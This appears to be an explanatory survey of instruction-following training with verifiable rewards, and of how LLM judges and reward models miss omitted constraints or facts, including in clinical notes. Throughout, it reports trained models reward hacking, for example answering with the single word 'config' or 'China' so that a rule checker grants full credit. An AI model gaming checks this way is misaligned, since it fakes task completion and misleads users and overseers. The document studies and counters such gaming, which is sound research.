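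Training raised the open model Tülu 3 8B's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The user also set a minimum length, required several keywords and asked for highlighted sections. The model filled its response with the keywords in bold, repeated over and over.

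Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a reward model that scores overall quality. If V is the reward from the program and S the score from the reward model, the final reward is:

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0

A full menu without commas would get a reward of 2 if the reward model rated it highly, and the bare title would probably get 0.5. An excellent menu with one comma would still get 0, less than the title. With the combined reward, Tülu recovered to 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 86.1% on IFEval, but it reached only 30% on IFBench, losing most of its improvement on unfamiliar rules.

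A stricter remedy, like the last column of the invented table, is to reward a response only if it meets the rules and an LLM judge also finds that it does what the user wanted. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *IFDECORATOR*. To measure cheating, they wrote trap requests and kept them out of training. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, and a model that takes the shortcut returns the word "title" in brackets. Adding the judge's check reduced the share of traps on which the model cheated from 14.53% to 7.60%. Such traps can detect only the shortcuts that researchers have thought of.

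### Rules against quality in 2026

Newer and stronger models also lose the task this way. In October 2026, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* compared leading models' responses to IFBench requests with and without the added rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request itself. All the tested models scored well without the rules but lower with them, and those that satisfied the most rules tended to have the largest drops in score.

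DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one plain request with an explanation that scored 9.33. When a rule required exactly five numbers, its entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The judges gave that response 2.00, but the program gave it full credit.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable. A response in which every third word is French will look poor as an answer to a request that doesn't mention French. Models that obey more of these odd rules will therefore tend to get lower ratings, which could explain part of the pattern. It can't explain DeepSeek's response, because a normal explanation could easily have included five numbers.

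The same study compared three pairs of published OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later model satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers. Those training runs also covered other tasks, so rule-following may not be the only cause. The researchers isolated its effect better in their own runs, which trained small Qwen3 and Tülu models on rules alone. Across five set-ups, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

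Training lowered quality by 1.26 points on average even on prompts where the models satisfied the rule both before and after. One user asked what a piece of Python code does and wanted no word repeated more than five times. Before training, the model gave a clear explanation in three sentences. After training, it answered "config". Both answers satisfy the rule and earn the full reward, so the reward did not favor the useful one.

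### Rewarding answers that fit the request

The researchers use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward leaves out. If x is the request, c the rules and y the response, then:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The program's check stands in for the first factor on the right, which concerns whether the response meets the rules. The second factor, p(y | x), is how likely the response would be if the user had made the same request without any rules. "Config" is a very unlikely way to explain a function, but the usual reward leaves out the second factor.

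Their correction, called CALIF, uses a copy of the model from before training to estimate the missing factor. For each response, it calculates the average log probability per token, given only the request:

ℓ(y) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the response. In one example, a user asked about relativistic speed and wanted an emoji after every sentence. The original model wrote an explanation with an ℓ of −1.25. After ordinary rule training, the model wrote two nearly empty sentences with an ℓ of −5.05.

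Simply rewarding a high ℓ created a new shortcut. Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat phrases, which are easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF therefore sets a range. The lower limit, ℓ₀, comes from the original model's response to the request with the rules, and the upper limit, ℓ₁, from its response without them. If v is the share of rules satisfied and ℓ₀ is below ℓ₁, the reward is:

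- v if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- v + 0.1 if ℓ is between the limits and v is above 0
- 0 if ℓ is above ℓ₁

Even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every response passes the check and half of them earn the bonus, those have an advantage of +1 and the rest have −1. While some responses still fail, the difference between failing (0) and passing (1) matters far more than the bonus, and an empty answer that passes still gets a higher reward than a good one that fails.

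On average across the five set-ups, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality almost unchanged, at 4.59. This was a little over two fifths of the gain from ordinary training, without the drop in quality. On three other benchmarks, whose rubrics also cover content, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while ordinary training did so in 14.

CALIF uses the original model's answers as its standard, which limits what it can fix. If that model tends to include hazelnuts in menus for guests with allergies, those menus will also fall within the range.

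### Putting the task into the reward

The remaining option is to check the content itself. The training version of LIFT, Goldstein and colleagues' benchmark of document-drafting tasks, does this. A request for an article on the Ice Hockey World Championships might require one section to be in German and to trace the event's origins. A program checks the language and an LLM judge checks the history, and both results count towards the reward.

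The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on these tasks and, separately, on Pyatkin and colleagues' data, where responses are rewarded only for following the rules. In the rules-only training, the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still earned at least 0.8 out of 1. One request asked for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911–12 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model responded with only the word "China" and received the full reward.

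With LIFT, the median response length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no short response scored that highly. Part of the difference in length comes from LIFT's requests, which are for whole documents. But length also didn't collapse when Goldstein and colleagues used a version without outlines, which is closer in form to the other data. The topics still differed, so the cleanest comparison would train on the LIFT requests twice, once with the content checks and once without them.

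The table shows how each kind of training changed the model's scores after 180 steps.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rules only | LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT's own benchmark | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Each method mainly improved the tests that resembled its training data. LIFT gained less than a point on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which resemble neither method's training data. It prevented the empty answers, but these results don't show that it made the model much better at following other kinds of instruction.

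LIFT's reward also depends on how well the judge, Gemma 4 31B, detects missing content. People checked 305 of the judge's decisions and found 78 in which the response failed the constraint. The judge had accepted 45 of those responses, and it accepted 68 when it received the whole document instead of the relevant section.

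## Whether language models used as judges notice what is missing

The judge that supplied LIFT's rewards accepted 45 of the 78 responses that people found to have failed a constraint. LLM judges also grade many benchmarks, so a judge that overlooks a missing constraint can hide the problem in benchmark scores and make it worse through training. Researchers have measured how often judges make this mistake by giving them responses or documents with a known fault.

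### A polished answer to a different request

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, an early test of this kind. Each of its 419 instructions comes with one response that follows it and one that doesn't, and the judge has to pick the one that does. The researchers adapted 100 of the pairs from existing collections of human preferences and designed the other 319 to mislead a judge.

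For 134 of the misleading pairs, the wrong response was an answer to a neighbouring instruction:

1. The researchers took an instruction from a dataset and searched the same dataset for the most similar one that still asked for something different.
2. A small LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters answered the original instruction.
3. For the wrong response, they used the dataset's own answer to the neighbouring instruction, which came from a stronger model or a person.

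They then discarded the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right and checked the rest by hand. For the host who wants a nut-free menu, a neighbouring request might be for any three-course dinner. A polished answer to that request could easily include hazelnut soup and still look better than a plain nut-free menu.

With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 64.2% of the neighbour pairs, where guessing would give 50%. General rules, such as putting the instruction ahead of other qualities, raised its accuracy on the neighbour pairs to 78.7%. When GPT-4 also had to explain its reasoning before choosing, accuracy fell to 75.0%. Zeng and colleagues found that the explanations often favoured the more polished response. Two human experts agreed on 95% of a sample of the misleading pairs.

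Those judges are three years old, and current models would probably do better. But *IF-RewardBench* found a similar weakness in Gemini 3 Pro, which was much better at recognizing satisfied constraints than violated ones. LLMBar also makes the task easier by always including a correct response for comparison. In the experiments with banned words and punctuation, judges noticed far less when they saw one response at a time.

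### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the more basic ability to find missing text when the complete original is also in the prompt. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes, then asked the model to list the missing lines. The benchmark has 4,302 tasks, averaging about 5,000 tokens each.

The score combines precision (P), the share of listed lines that were really missing, with recall (R), the share of missing lines that the model listed:

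F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that copied the whole original would have perfect recall but poor precision, so its score would be low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6% with reasoning on, scoring 96.0% on numbers, 72.7% on poems and 40.0% on code. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, averaging 71.2%. Switching reasoning off lowered Claude's average by less than three points.

Models found inserted lines much more easily than deleted lines. When Fu and colleagues added lines to poems, all three models they tested scored close to 99.5%. For deleted lines, the same models without reasoning scored 73.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 32.8% (Llama 4 Maverick) and 30.2% (GPT-4.1 mini). However, the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, so a model could have picked out many of them by subject without comparing the two versions. Lines from another poem by the same poet would make a fairer test.

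Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues suggest that longer gaps are easier because a model can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that is still there. *No More Free Lunch* (2026), which includes a similar task with sentences removed from book passages, also describes scattered single deletions as hard and large gaps as easy. The nut allergy may take up only one sentence, so its omission may be hard for a judge to notice.

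### Whether attention is the cause

Fu and colleagues propose that the difficulty comes from how attention works. A model weights each earlier token by comparing a query from the current position with that token's key. A deleted line has keys in the original text but none in the edited copy, so the model can't attend to the gap itself and has to infer that a line in the original has no match. Because attention weights add up to one, an unsuccessful search may return a mixture of other lines and no clear signal that the line is absent.

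To test this, the researchers put a marker wherever they had deleted a line. The table gives average scores without reasoning.

| Model | No marker | The words "missing line" | A row of underlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% | 46.5% |

The models could evidently identify much more of the missing text when markers showed where it had been. But the markers reveal how many lines are missing as well as where, which would help a person comparing two long poems just as much. The result fits the attention hypothesis but doesn't rule out others, such as models losing their place in a long comparison. Even without a marker, the model can still attend to the line break that remains between the neighbouring lines.

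A better test would put the same neutral symbol after every line of the edited copy, whether or not the next line was missing. The model would then have a position to attend to at every possible gap, but no information about which gaps were real. If scores still rose, the evidence for the attention hypothesis would be much stronger.

### A rerun with a newer model

*Croissant Tasks* (2026) proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks. It includes a May 2026 rerun on Claude Sonnet 4 that used the original prompts and a more general prompt.

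| Material | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4, original prompts | Claude Sonnet 4, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 72.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Numbers | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Code changes | 40.0% | 44.7% | 23.4% |

The low scores on code came from false alarms. With the original prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 found 99.9% of the missing lines, but it listed about 13 lines per task when fewer than four were missing, so most of the lines it listed were still there.

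Some of the improvement comes from how the researchers processed the data rather than from the newer model. The first full run with the original prompts scored 71.3% across all tasks pooled. The researchers then processed the data in chunks of 80 rows and reran chunks that failed automatic checks, which raised the score to 96.1%.

Fu and colleagues point out that a short program could solve the whole benchmark, so a model that can write and run code shouldn't need to find the missing lines by reading. The program would work because the remaining lines are identical in both versions. It would not help a judge decide whether a menu accounts for an allergy, or whether a doctor's note records in different words what a patient said.

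### One missing fact in a clinical note

AI scribes draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. The most common type of failure was missing or incorrect information about allergies and medication.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion study from August 2026, tested whether a judge that reads the transcript and the note can catch such failures. Fox, Markham and colleagues ran it at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools. They needed notes with one known error, and they built 500 pairs as follows:

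1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls checked the list. On 27 consultations for which the researchers had written their own lists, this method recovered 646 of 650 facts.
2. The researchers used the lists to correct existing notes. They couldn't treat clinicians' notes as the standard, because all 98 that they audited differed from the transcript in some important way.
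3. They made a copy of each corrected note with a single error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, and in the other 202 they added or altered one.
4. Models from different families checked the deletions. They rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

The researchers compared eight judge designs, all using one GPT model with reasoning off. Some designs checked only that the transcript supported everything in the note, while others also checked that nothing important was missing. The judge either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and it ran either once or eight times with the results combined.

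To see whether a judge could tell the two notes in a pair apart, the researchers calculated its paired discrimination:

D = (W + T/2) / N

D = (W + T/2)/N, where N is the number of pairs, W is the number in which the flawed note scores lower than the clean one, and T is the number of ties. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 on average. In one design, the judge gave each note a single score for accuracy and completeness. It scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so D = 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585.

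Across the eight designs, D was 0.79 to 0.94 for commissions and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. D for omissions was only 0.54 to 0.63 even in the four designs that included a question about completeness. The other four had no such question, so their failure to detect omissions is unsurprising. Two designs rerun with a Gemini model showed a similar gap, with D at 0.95 and 0.96 for commissions but 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions.

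A similar gap appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught wrongly added entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. The measured gap was smaller for a frontier model, which caught wrongly added entries about 1.4 to 1.5 times as often as missing ones. But it also proposed additions to lists that the researchers had left intact, and it did not find real omissions reliably more often than it made these unnecessary proposals.

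### Changing how the judge is asked

In normal use, a judge sees a single note and must decide whether to flag it without a clean copy for comparison. The table shows how often several judges flagged notes with an omission and how often they flagged clean notes.

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no, asked once | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, asked once | 40.3% | 31.8% |
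| Accuracy and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Composo's own judge, told that omissions are not errors | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| The same judge, told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Asking about completeness made the judge flag four times as many notes with omissions, but false alarms rose almost as steeply. The question mostly made the judge quicker to flag any note, without helping it tell complete notes from incomplete ones. Asking for scores instead of yes-or-no answers made it flag fewer notes, both with and without omissions. Asking eight times instead of once slightly improved its ability to tell paired notes apart, but not enough to make it useful on single notes.

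The change to Composo's own judge is an exception because detection rose without more false alarms. Deleting the sentence that excluded omissions didn't help. Detection improved only when the researchers told the judge to report omissions, and even then its paired discrimination for them was 0.556.

The researchers also used GEPA, which has a model repeatedly rewrite a prompt using feedback on its mistakes and keeps the versions that score better. The winning prompt for the best of the eight designs raised that design's paired discrimination by only 0.004 on notes that the search had not used.

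All of these judges ran with reasoning off and a short answer limit to keep costs low. With reasoning on, a judge that scored accuracy and completeness improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on omissions. It also got better at detecting commissions, so the gap between the two remained. The choice of model matters too. The Gemini judge that checked completeness flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of clean ones, much better than any of the eight GPT designs.

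### Listing the facts before checking the note

The question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing it with a separate question about each fact. Suppose a patient with a skin infection tells the doctor that she is allergic to clindamycin, an antibiotic. The note describes the infection and the treatment accurately but leaves out the allergy. Their method would check it like this:

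1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 in a typical consultation. It can't be influenced by what the note covers, because it hasn't seen the note.
2. Another model call removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all, and takes a second look at any that seem absent.
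4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and names that fact.

For this invented consultation, part of the result might be:

| Fact from the transcript | Grade | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Allergic to clindamycin | Critical | No |
| The redness began three days ago | Supporting | Yes |
| Works in a bakery | Peripheral | No |

The missing allergy triggers a flag, and the missing job does not. A doctor who sees the flag knows exactly what to add.

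The last step matters because an average would hide the allergy, just as a per-constraint rate hides the hazelnuts in the host's menu. One missing fact out of 38 lowers a note's coverage by less than three percentage points. In a test on 178 notes, average coverage was 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. Flagging notes with low coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same model answers and the same false-alarm rate.

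A second version does all of this in one call, using a prompt from an earlier GEPA search that has the judge list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The prompt performed poorly with reasoning off, probably because the judge had no room to write the list. With reasoning on, the judge usually gave clean notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

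| | Separate steps | Single-call prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the flag contains | The missing fact and its grade | A score |

Both versions clearly outperform the eight original designs but still miss most omissions. The version with separate steps is also poor at detecting false additions if it relies on coverage, since an invented fact doesn't remove a real one. A developer who used it would need a second judge to check accuracy.

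The fact list alone accounts for only part of the gain. When the researchers gave the list to an ordinary judge but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A version that answered separately for each fact reached 0.79. The 0.63 figure comes from a single run, so the list's exact share of the gain is uncertain, but a judge can evidently still overlook an item on a complete list.

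### How far to trust the repair

The most obvious objection is that the method resembles the way the researchers built the test. They listed facts from the transcript both to create the omissions and to find them, so the method could do well on their pairs without being as good at finding the omissions that matter to doctors.

Fox and colleagues have some evidence against this. A simpler fact-checking method, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, told the paired notes apart about equally well. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the fact-listing method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which judgment came from which, and agreed with the fact-listing method every time. But the physician was one of the researchers, and ten disagreements are too few to estimate how often the method is right.

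The results were less clear on real notes. The researchers tried both versions on 261 notes from the commercial scribes, of which 87 had a verified omission. The version with separate steps flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes and 22.4% of the notes in which the audit had found no failure. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the flags in the second group may be correct, because the audit did not check that those notes were complete. Real notes also leave out many details on purpose.

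After the researchers reset its threshold on the real notes, the single call flagged 32.2% of notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. They didn't reset the threshold for the version with separate steps. Its flags were often specific, though. In 34 of the 45 notes with a verified omission that it flagged, the flag named the fact that the audit had found missing, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

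### A fact that appears somewhere else

Neither version can reliably detect when a fact is missing from its main place but appears elsewhere in the note. If the allergy section is blank but the treatment plan says "avoiding clindamycin because of allergy", the check for that fact succeeds and the note passes. A doctor who looks only at the allergy section could still prescribe the drug.

The test set has 57 such cases. The method with separate steps flagged none of them, and the single call flagged four, about as many as expected from its false-alarm rate. More reasoning didn't help ordinary judges with these cases either.

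The judge is arguably right to pass a note that contains the fact, because someone who reads the whole note can find it. In 37 of the 61 cases originally built, the second mention was in the section with the assessment and plan. But in 55 of the 61 it was under a different heading from the one the researchers had removed, so a reader might well miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would turn the problem into one of finding misplaced facts, but they have not tested this.

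### From a transcript to a request

The same method could check whether a response meets the constraints in a request. For the host's menu, a model that hasn't seen the menu would list the constraints in the request, marking the allergy as defining and the word limit as minor. A judge would then check each constraint separately and reject the menu if it broke a defining one. CFBench scores responses in a similar way, but with checklists that people reviewed.

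LLMBar provides some early evidence about lists that a model writes itself. In one variant, GPT-4 wrote criteria for a good response to each instruction before comparing the two candidates. Its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 83.2% on the neighbour pairs, but fell from 77.7% to 73.4% on 47 other pairs, in which GPT-4 had deliberately written an unhelpful response that looked good. That is too few pairs to show that the criteria did harm, but the result gives no reason to expect the criteria to help with every kind of error.

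How a judge looks for omissions can also change a study's conclusions. In IatroBench, Gringras measured whether Claude Opus left out more when a layperson asked a medical question than when a physician did. A structured evaluation, which checked responses for specific critical actions, found a gap of 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The benchmark's main judge found a gap of 0.06. But Opus graded its own responses in the structured evaluation, so the more detailed checks may not be the only reason the results differ.

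The clinical study tested facts that someone had said aloud, but a hidden constraint appears nowhere in the request. If the model that writes the list leaves out that the car has to be at the car wash, the judge won't check for it. A second model may not catch the gap, since the reviewers in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* were poor at finding missing entries.

The check would also have to change. A clinical note records a fact by stating it, but a response can state a constraint and still break it, as proposals in DriftBench did. A judge of the menu would therefore have to check whether each dish is safe for the guest, because checking only whether the menu mentions the allergy would be almost useless.

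A list can also contain a constraint that doesn't apply. On CORE-100, a description that wrongly implied a constraint made GPT-5.4 reject nearly every correct response. The benchmark's paired situations would suit a first test of the method, in which a model would list the constraints for each version before a judge saw any response. If the list left out the need to bring the car, the judge would probably accept advice to walk to the car wash to get the car washed. If the list included that need when the user only wanted a gift card, the judge would reject advice to walk.

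## Whether reward models and human raters notice what is missing

Most reward models take a request and a response and return a single score. Unlike an LLM judge, they can't be instructed to list the constraints in the request and check each one. They learn how to score from raters' comparisons of responses, so if the raters overlooked a missing constraint, or noticed it and still preferred the better-written response, the reward model learns to score responses the same way.

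### How comparisons become a score

If r is the score that a reward model gives a response, the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))]

The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, averaged over all the pairs that raters compared:

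Loss = log[1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)]

The loss is small when the preferred response already has a much higher score, and large when it has a lower one.

Suppose raters compare two menus for the host whose guest has a nut allergy: a plain, safe one and a beautifully written one that doesn't account for the allergy. If polish adds 1.2 to a menu's score and overlooking the allergy subtracts 0.8, the polished menu scores 0.4 higher. The formula then gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%, that raters prefer it.

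If raters really do split 60 to 40, the reward model should score the polished menu about 0.4 higher, because that difference gives the lowest average loss. More votes of the same kind would only confirm it. But if developers have a model write several menus and keep the one with the highest score, the polished menu beats the plain one every time, not 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning also pushes the model towards whichever menu scores higher, so a slight majority among raters can lead it to write the polished menu consistently.

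The same reward model would look better in a test that held polish constant. If two menus are equally polished, the one that accounts for the allergy scores 0.8 higher, and the formula predicts that raters choose it 69% of the time. A benchmark that only recorded which menu scored higher would mark the reward model correct.

### Pairs with one unmet constraint

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 444 pairs of responses. Its test, IFBench, is unrelated to the IFBench of Pyatkin and colleagues, which tests models that write responses. Each request included several constraints in its wording, some on length, format or keywords and others on content or style. GPT-4o wrote eight responses to each request, and each pair combined one that met every constraint with one that missed at least one. A reward model was right if it scored the first higher.

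The table shows accuracy by the number of constraints that the worse response missed. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Three or more missed (47 pairs) | Two missed (133 pairs) | One missed (264 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 72.3% | 66.2% | 59.5% |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 87.2% | 68.4% | 56.1% |
| INF-ORM 70B | 78.7% | 69.2% | 53.8% |
| o3-mini, prompted as a judge | 81.9% | 76.3% | 64.6% |
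| ArmoRM with added checks | 78.7% | 69.2% | 78.0% |

The six trained reward models scored between 53.8% and 59.8% when a single constraint was missing. With 264 pairs, the lowest of these scores is hard to distinguish from guessing. The largest model in the table, INF-ORM, was the weakest on these pairs.

The last row shows the remedy that Peng and colleagues propose. GPT-4o mini reads the request, extracts the constraints that a program could check, and writes Python code to check them. The method adds the share of checks that a response passes to ArmoRM's score. When the researchers replaced the code checks with a direct score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy over all the pairs fell from 75.5% to 60.4%, so most of the improvement came from running the checks and not from consulting a second model.

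The gain is 18.5 points when one constraint is missing but only 3 when two are, although two missing constraints should be easier to find. Perhaps the constraints in the second group were more often matters of content or style, which the code doesn't check. The answer key is also somewhat doubtful, because *IF-RewardBench* lists GPT-4o, not people, as the annotator of these pairs.

Better rewards led to better training results. The researchers used each reward system to choose the best and worst of eight responses that a small model, Zephyr-7B, had written to each of 20,000 requests, then trained the model on those pairs. It scored 52.7% on IFEval after training on ArmoRM's choices and 58.2% after training on those of an open-model version of the checking system. IFEval consists of constraints that a program can check, so it favours this method. Such a program would not flag marzipan as containing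 almonds unless someone had written that fact into it.

Adding the checks to the score also leaves the trade-off in place, because a response that fails a check can make up the lost points with enough polish. For a defining constraint, failure would have to reduce the whole reward to zero, so that a menu that ignores the allergy scores nothing however well it is written.

### One correct response among four

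*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the choice harder by giving reward models four responses, only one of which is correct, so guessing scores 25%. Of its 1,865 prompts, 160 are in Precise Instruction Following, one of the benchmark's six parts. Each of these combines a real user's question with a constraint of the kind used in Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench. One is a request for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All the sample responses explain the word's Greek origin, but only one has the emojis in the right places.

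The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, chose correctly on 66.3% of these prompts. The other trained reward models in the overall top 21 scored 35% to 51%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 61.9%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%. With only 160 prompts, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

The benchmark's Focus section contains wrong responses that answer a slightly different question, much like the misleading pairs in LLMBar. For example, a user asks about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong responses discuss its effects on the environment or on public opinion. The leading trained reward models scored 87% to 98% on this section. They detect off-topic responses much better than on-topic responses that break a rule, as a dinner menu full of nuts would if the user had asked for none.

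Training on more data or starting from a larger model did not fix this. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models from several starting models and two collections of preferences. The best version of each combination scored between 31.9% and 45.0% on precise instructions. When trained on both collections together, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B scored 41.9%, while one built on the 8B version scored 44.4%.

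These scores are also a poor guide to training results, so a developer can't choose a reward model from them alone. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model separately with each of 17 reward models. Nine of the reward models had overall benchmark scores from about 50% to 69%, yet the models they produced were almost equally good, averaging 59.5 to 60.7 on nine tasks. Several reward models with higher benchmark scores produced worse models, apparently because they came from a different model family or had learned from different kinds of prompts.

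### Whether a good response that misses the constraint is worse

In the precise-instruction part, one model wrote all four responses to each prompt. Malik and colleagues did this because they considered it unclear whether a response that answers the question poorly but meets the constraint is better than one that answers well but misses it. Using one model keeps quality roughly equal, so the better response is the one that meets the constraint. They also removed constraints that made responses noticeably worse, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

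Their doubt is justified for emojis, since someone who wants to understand the word "politics" would probably prefer a clear explanation without emojis to a confused one with them. It isn't justified for a defining constraint, because a response that misses one is useless by definition. The right answer therefore depends on the kind of constraint that is missing, which the benchmark does not label.

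Keeping quality equal makes the benchmark fairer, but it also removes the conflict in the invented example between a polished answer and one that accounts for the allergy. Even the 66.3% may therefore overstate how well reward models favor the response that meets a constraint when the other response is more attractive.

### Standings in March 2026

*IF-RewardBench* compared 22 judges and reward models in March 2026. For each of 842 instructions, they rank up to eight responses from a single model. The ranking score is Kendall's correlation, τ, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if as many pairs are in the right order as in the wrong one. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

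Human annotators reached 0.755, or about 88% of pairs, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.609, or about 80%. No dedicated reward model exceeded 0.2, or 60%. The comparison is not quite even, because Gemini checked responses against a list of constraints, while the reward models gave one overall score without a list. But many developers also use a single score without a list in training.

*IF-RewardBench* leaves out the same conflict as RewardBench 2, and one more. The better response in a pair must meet every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. Annotators then removed pairs in which the worse response was better written. The first rule can't rank a nut-free menu that uses numbers against one that has the requested dashes but contains hazelnuts, because each meets a constraint that the other misses, even though the host could easily choose between them.

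### A separate score for each constraint

A reward model can also learn to judge one constraint at a time. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, trained such a model without human labels. They took a request and added constraints in stages:

1. A model answers the request with the first k − 1 constraints.
2. The researchers add constraint k, and the model answers again.
3. The second response becomes an example that satisfies constraint k, and the first becomes an example that doesn't.
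4. The reward model learns to estimate the probability that a given response satisfies a given constraint.

For a new response, the system checks countable constraints with programs and the others with the reward model, then averages the results. The labels in step 3 use much the same idea as the deletion test and can be wrong for the same reasons. But in 50 groups of responses that students ranked, the order implied by the labels had a Kendall correlation of 0.94 with the students' order.

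To compare reward models, the researchers ranked another set of responses by hand. The first study used 50 groups of five responses, which met from one to five constraints. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) added 50 groups with four constraints and trained Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with each source of rewards. Before training, the model scored 61.7% on IFEval and 41.7% on FollowBench.

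| Source of rewards | Correlation with people, four constraints | Correlation with people, five constraints | IFEval after training | FollowBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B as judge, one constraint at a time | 0.780 | 0.748 | 72.5% | 51.1% |
| QwQ-32B as judge, whole request | 0.767 | 0.732 | 69.9% | 45.8% |
| Per-constraint reward model (7B) | 0.627 | 0.612 | 71.7% | 49.1% |
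| Bradley-Terry reward model (7B) | 0.593 | 0.488 | 65.6% | 39.4% |

The per-constraint model agreed with people better than the Bradley-Terry model did, especially with five constraints, and training with it produced a better model. Training with the Bradley-Terry rewards lowered the FollowBench score below its starting point. The larger judge agreed with people best, but it took 37 seconds to score a group of five responses, compared with 0.3 seconds for the per-constraint model. That difference matters when training requires scoring many thousands of responses.

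Scoring constraints separately may not explain the whole improvement. When Ren and colleagues had QwQ-32B judge one constraint at a time instead of the whole request, its agreement with people rose by less than two points on a 100-point scale. The two small reward models also had different training objectives, one using labels for single constraints and the other using comparisons of whole responses, so the labels may have helped.

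The human rankings in this test mostly reflect how many constraints an answer meets, and the training reward averages the constraint scores, so neither gives the allergy more weight than a title. But a per-constraint model scores the allergy separately, whereas a Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single overall score. With the separate score, a developer who knew the allergy was the defining constraint could reject answers that violate it.

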